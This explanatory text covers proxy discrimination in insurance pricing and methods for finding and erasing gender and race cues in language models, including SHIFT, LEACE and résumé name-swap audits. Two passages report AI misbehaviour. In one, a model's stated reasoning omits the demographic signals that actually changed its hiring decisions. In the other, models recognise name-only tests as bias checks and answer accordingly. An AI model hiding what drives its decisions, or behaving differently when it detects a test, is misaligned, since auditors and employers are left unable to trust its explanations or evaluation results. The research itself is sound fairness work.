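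Consumer groups reply that prediction alone is too weak a test. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) objected that insurers who need not show a connection could price by any characteristic, such as hair colour. The FTC itself acknowledged that people can get into financial trouble for reasons unrelated to how they drive. These people still pay more, and improving their credit may not make them safer drivers. Pricing by driving record, in contrast, gives people a reason to avoid accidents.

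Requiring a rational explanation is meant as a compromise between requiring only prediction and requiring proof of cause. In a definition that DISB quotes, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents the state regulators, calls such an explanation a "plausible narrative" that links a variable to real circumstances or behaviour contributing to losses. But it is unclear whether credit scores meet this standard. The FTC listed several plausible narratives but could not confirm any. DISB, using the same definition, wrote that there are arguably no rational explanations for why the scores predict accidents. Because the requirement depends so much on what a regulator finds plausible, it will not restrict insurers consistently.

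The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020, *Iowa Law Review*) are more concerned with what learning systems do when the law forbids using an attribute that really predicts the outcome. Such a system will find proxies for the attribute, and will get better at this as models and datasets grow. They call this proxy discrimination. Unlike disparate impact in general, it requires that the neutral feature be useful to the company at least partly because it tracks the protected attribute. By this definition, only about a tenth of the 10% increase the FTC found for African American drivers was proxy discrimination, and the rest was other disparate impact.

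Demanding a plausible explanation for each feature would do little against a model that spreads the information across hundreds of them. Prince and Schwarcz instead suggest allowing only approved kinds of discrimination, making companies collect and disclose data on protected groups, or requiring models that isolate the predictive power of acceptable variables. The last is close to Pope and Sydnor's remedy and likewise requires someone to decide which variables are acceptable.

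### What the rules require

None of the main rules makes insurers prove that a rating factor causes claims. Colorado's law comes closest to accepting prediction alone. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) explicitly covers credit scores. It treats the use of data as unfairly discriminatory if the data correlate with a protected attribute and their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group that exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with losses and costs. An insurer can therefore defend a racial gap by showing that it matches a gap in claims, whatever causes the claims. In August 2025 the state extended its risk-management rules from life insurers to car and health insurers. As InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) explains, car insurers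 have had to supply evidence of compliance on request since July 2026. The law does not make them ask customers about their race, so many will have to test for discrimination using inferred race.

In a 2024 circular letter, New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers that the relationship between a variable and the risk should be rational as well as empirical and statistically significant. If a model affects a protected group disproportionately, the insurer should have a legitimate explanation and look for a less discriminatory alternative. This last step goes further than Colorado's definition, because a factor that matches losses could still fail if another worked about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

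Other states regulate credit history directly. In 2007, the FTC counted 27 states that had adopted or closely followed a model law that stops insurers from raising rates solely because of credit information. Hawaii banned the use of credit information in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts effectively banned the scores through their control of rates.

Federal policy has moved away from judging practices by their effects. An executive order of April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order sets no standard for how a rating factor must relate to claims. It left state insurance laws in place but directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules.

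The European Union forbids insurers to charge men and women different prices, however well sex predicts claims. EU law originally allowed an exception where accurate statistics showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk, but the Court of Justice struck it down in the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, with effect from December 2012. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still let insurers use a feature correlated with sex if it is a risk factor in its own right. For example, insurers may use engine size even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. The added-attribute test is one way to check whether a feature qualifies, since a feature that predicts claims in its own right should keep most of its weight once sex is in the model.

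## Biographies and résumés: finding and removing gender and race cues in language models

An insurer can stop using credit scores by deleting a column from its data, but a language model that reads biographies or résumés has no gender or race column to delete. As with the chest X-ray networks, a developer has to find the features the model has learned before deciding what to do about them.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 short online biographies of people in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They removed the opening sentence of each biography, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

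Their simplest classifier uses only which words occur in the text. It recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but a smaller share of those it recognised:

(0.146 × 54.5%) / (0.146 × 54.5% + 0.854 × 71%) = 11.6%

A recruiter who used the classifier to search for surgeons would therefore see a group with an even smaller share of women than the profession has. If candidates had to pass five such screens in a row, all with these rates, women's share would fall to 4.4%. In other occupations too, the classifier tended to miss people of whichever gender was rarer.

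The researchers then deleted first names and words such as "she" and "Mr", and retrained. Overall accuracy hardly changed and the gender gaps shrank, but some remained large. A separate network could still tell the person's gender 68.2% of the time, in a test with equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. The occupation network also put more weight on the word "women" than before, apparently as a proxy for gender. So many ordinary words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible.

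### Switching features off

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used the same biographies for a harder problem. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

A classifier trained on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, got the occupation right for 61.9% of the test biographies, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. It therefore correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

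The group-based remedies for images need some training examples that break the misleading pattern, but the training data here had none. Marks and colleagues instead proposed SHIFT, a four-step method.

1. Split the network's activity into features. Inside the network, each word of the text produces long lists of numbers. A single number, or neuron, usually plays a part in many unrelated patterns, so it is hard to interpret. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

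   activity = f₁ × pattern 1 + f₂ × pattern 2 + … + constant + remainder

   For any given text, most of the f's are zero. People can often tell what the remaining patterns respond to.

2. Measure each feature's effect on the output. If m measures the classifier's error on a text, the effect of a feature f is

   m(text | do(f = 0)) − m(text)

Running this intervention separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from the slope of m. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.

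3. Judge which features are relevant to the job. A person looks at the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.

4. Set the irrelevant features to zero. The developer can then retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still off.

An invented example shows why the retraining can matter. Suppose a classifier predicts "nurse" when this score is above zero:

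score = 3 × (female language) + 1 × (hospital words) − 2

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and only nurses' biographies contain hospital words.

| Person | Original score | Female language switched off | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Male nurse | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Female professor | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Male professor | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The original classifier gets the male nurse and the female professor wrong. With the gender feature switched off, it labels everyone a professor, because hospital words alone are not enough to raise the score above zero. Retraining with hospital words as the only remaining cue raises their weight from 1 to 4.

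The table below gives the real results. The ideal value in the middle column is 50%, because gender and occupation are unrelated in the test data.

| Method | Occupation correct | Answer matches gender | Occupation correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
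| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT did better than concept bottleneck probing, an older method that classifies a text only by how closely it matches a list of concepts. With retraining, SHIFT was as accurate on average as a classifier trained on balanced data. Switching off neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which ones.

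Pythia-70M is a very small model, and telling nurses from professors is an easy task. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Without retraining, SHIFT raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 72.8% on the smaller model and from 70.8% to 77.1% on the larger. With retraining, it reached 94.2% and 96.0%. A simpler baseline, which fits a classifier to a small number of the same features, reached 90.5% and 95.0%. Yin and colleagues' own method, which ranks features by regression instead of intervention before a person judges them, did slightly better than SHIFT and ran several times faster. On this task, measuring effects by intervention seems to matter less than having interpretable features and retraining without the unwanted ones.

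*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes two automatic versions of SHIFT that replace the person who judges the features. In one, a language model judges them. In the other, a program switches off the features that best predict gender, which requires the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without.

### Causes of the output and causes of the outcome

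Switching off a feature shows whether it affects the classifier's answer. It says nothing about how people become nurses. For that, we need a causal graph of the world outside the network:

Gender → pronouns

Gender → occupation → words about the work

Pronouns and occupation have a common cause, so their correlation is spurious. Words about the work are an effect of the occupation, so they are causally relevant. Inside the classifier, however, the two kinds of feature look alike, because switching off either one changes the output. In the third step of SHIFT, a person supplies the knowledge needed to tell them apart.

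The causal graph is not enough to decide which cues a classifier should use. Gender is a cause of occupation in this graph, since it influences which careers people enter, yet Marks and colleagues wanted the classifier to ignore it. A recruiter looking for nurses wants evidence of nursing, and gender is poor evidence of that even if it helps explain who becomes a nurse.

Other features are harder to classify. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may specialize in different parts of an occupation. A feature that responds to midwifery would then be both a proxy for gender and good evidence that someone is a nurse. Whether to keep it is the same sort of question as whether Berkeley could let applicants' sex affect admission through their choice of department.

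A feature can also differ between groups without producing a visible gap in decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared a model's average activity on résumés that suited a job with its average activity on résumés that did not. The difference gives a direction, and moving the model's activity along it changes hiring decisions. Demographic groups differed along such directions, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly. Perhaps the differences rarely moved a candidate across the hiring cutoff. If so, a gap could appear with a stricter cutoff or a different job.

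### Erasing gender from the whole network

Linear concept erasure does not require anybody to interpret features. The developer labels a set of texts by gender and then alters the network's activity so that no linear classifier, meaning one that adds up weighted numbers, can predict gender from it better than a constant guess. This requires making the average activity equal for men and women. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change that achieves this. When the gender G of each text is known, the new activity is

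X′ = X − [covariance of X and G / variance of G] × (G − average of G)

This subtracts the part of the activity that gender predicts, much as the fair rule for the red cars subtracted group membership from the colour score.

Equalizing the averages for women and men can introduce a new disparity. Suppose that half of the biographies are women's, that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and that the rest are professors. One number in the network is 1 for nurses and 0 for professors, so it averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Erasure subtracts 0.3 for every woman and adds 0.3 for every man, which makes both averages 0.5. But female nurses now have a value of 0.7 and male nurses 1.3, although both started at 1. If the values are at all noisy, a classifier will miss female nurses more often than male ones.

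*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this kind of erasure, over all texts together, from erasure within each category of the task. Erasure within categories would have left the number unchanged, because the number did not differ between male and female nurses or between male and female professors. Choosing between the two kinds of erasure resembles choosing between demographic parity and equalised odds.

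In the training data for SHIFT, all the women were nurses and all the men were professors. Erasing gender with those labels would also erase everything a linear classifier could use to predict occupation. Linear erasure therefore needs data that includes some male nurses or female professors, whereas SHIFT uses a person's judgement to separate gender from occupation.

The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. If a number is −1 for half of the women, +1 for the other half and 0 for all the men, its average is the same for both genders, but a nonlinear classifier can still predict gender from its absolute value. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a method that also removes such information. On the biographies, it reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance, while a classifier could still predict occupation with 74% accuracy.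 At the same level of erasure, occupation accuracy was only 56% and 61% with two versions of Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method.

On the full set of 28 occupations, linear erasure with LEACE lowered accuracy only slightly, from 81.3% to 81.1%, according to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025). It also did little to narrow the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their occupation, which fell from 14.2 to 12.1 points, or to 13.1 if the final layer was retrained. The remaining gap could be due partly to nonlinear information about gender and partly to real differences in the work that men and women in the same occupation describe.

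In concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, the developer chooses unwanted directions in the network's activity, blocks them while the network learns a new task, and then removes the block. The network could not reduce its error by using those directions during training, so it should have learned another way to do the task. The retraining step in SHIFT has a similar purpose, but it adjusts only the final classifier. With either method, someone still has to decide which directions or features are unwanted.

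### Changing the name on a résumé

An occupation predicted from a biography can be checked against the person's actual occupation, but there is usually no agreed right answer about whom to interview. Researchers therefore test résumé screening by changing only the candidate's name. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004 by sending fictitious résumés to American employers.

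The researcher sets the name, so a systematic difference in decisions must be an effect of the name. The test changes the perceived attribute, like changing the sex on a Berkeley application form, and does not require settling whether race or sex can itself be a cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping the gendered words in the biographies, which changed 5.5% of their simplest classifier's predictions. They point out that this does not show what the classifier would predict if the person had been of the other gender, because the rest of the biography might also have been different.

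A name also signals more than race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four language models what a set of names conveyed. All four identified the intended race every time. One model rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower in social status, while another rated none that way. No model rated any White-coded name as lower in status. Some models also rated the Black-coded names as less familiar. A difference in how a model treats the two groups of names could therefore be partly a response to class or rarity.

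A model that shows only a small gap between names may still be unfair when the names are removed. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 nameless résumés for Singapore, changing details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 models tested could infer ethnicity and gender from these details, and favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

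Averages can also hide effects on individuals, as they hid the differences between departments at Berkeley. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that when models scored candidates from résumé summaries, changing the name shifted individual candidates' scores, but in no consistent direction.

Swapping the name on a résumé leaves the qualifications unchanged, so it cannot measure disparities that arise through qualifications. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 artificial résumés in which education, experience, names and addresses vary with gender and race roughly as they do in the American population. They split each model's gap between groups into a direct effect and two indirect paths, one through qualifications and one through name and address. In 53 of 120 tests, both paths mattered. In 6, the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so checking only the overall gap would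 have shown no disparity.

The direct effects that Yu and colleagues report are difficult to interpret. They found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests where the résumé did not state the attribute or include a photograph, and concluded that the models had inferred the attribute from cues such as names or education. But an influence through the name belongs to the name path, not the direct effect. The models receive only the résumé, so a direct effect must come from résumé details that the recorded variables miss, or from errors in the estimates. Yu and colleagues also accept that which path is fair is a normative question.

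### Why anti-bias instructions failed

Early name-swapping studies found that a simple instruction to ignore race and gender removed most bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this also works in more realistic conditions. They asked three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 in two sizes and Mistral Small 24B) whether to interview candidates, based on real information technology résumés with the names changed. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

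With a short prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.) Clear gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

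The praise for diversity on Meta's page does not seem to explain the direction of the gap, which was about as large after the researchers deleted those passages and also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir. The experiments do not establish why the instructions stopped working. An instruction leaves information about race and gender in the network and works only if the model does not use it, which depended on the rest of the prompt in ways that were hard to predict.

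Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the demographic signal, but its written reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender. An employer who audits a screening system by reading its explanations could easily miss a gap between groups that swapping names would reveal.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' internal activity. They ran each model on artificial decision scenarios and averaged its activity for White and Black candidates, and for men and women. The difference between two averages gives a direction for race or gender. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves its activity v to the midpoint between the groups along each direction:

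v′ = v − (position of v along the direction − midpoint) × direction

For example, if the average position along the race direction is 4 for White candidates and 2 for Black candidates, the edit sets every candidate's position to 3. It applies to every word and every layer of the network.

This usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college. The open models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over members of groups from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but an edit built from different data about race removed most of this gap, which is good evidence that the models were responding to race.

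Removing gender and race cues lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma-3. An employer can use the method only with access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell models over the internet do not normally provide.

### How newer models behave

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications for real American job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was White-coded or Black-coded. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose White names 2.1 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with human recruiters. It also favoured men by 1.9 points.

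Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap on race or gender. Gao and colleagues think that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage explain the reversal, but they did not test this. Their evidence about older models comes from GPT-3.5 alone.

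Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. On a five-point scale, Black names scored about 0.05 points higher than White ones. Being listed first among four candidates moved a person up 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least as large as any demographic one.

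The audit's most obvious test revealed little. When four candidates differed only in their names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They rarely gave that explanation for rankings in which the names were spread over applications of different quality, and those rankings provided the useful evidence.

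Both audits used short prompts and, where possible, turned off the models' reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias under similar conditions, before they added details about the company. The audits' results are therefore good evidence that newer models have small gaps or none in simple tests, but much weaker evidence about screening systems in real companies.

The direction of bias can also depend on what the model is deciding. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. Some models offered women about 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, notes that most earlier work found higher scores for women, but that gendered language in a job advertisement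 may reverse this.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found a pay gap in favour of men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary. The estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher on average for the men's versions. But these versions described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". In a smaller test on four of the models, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the pay gap.
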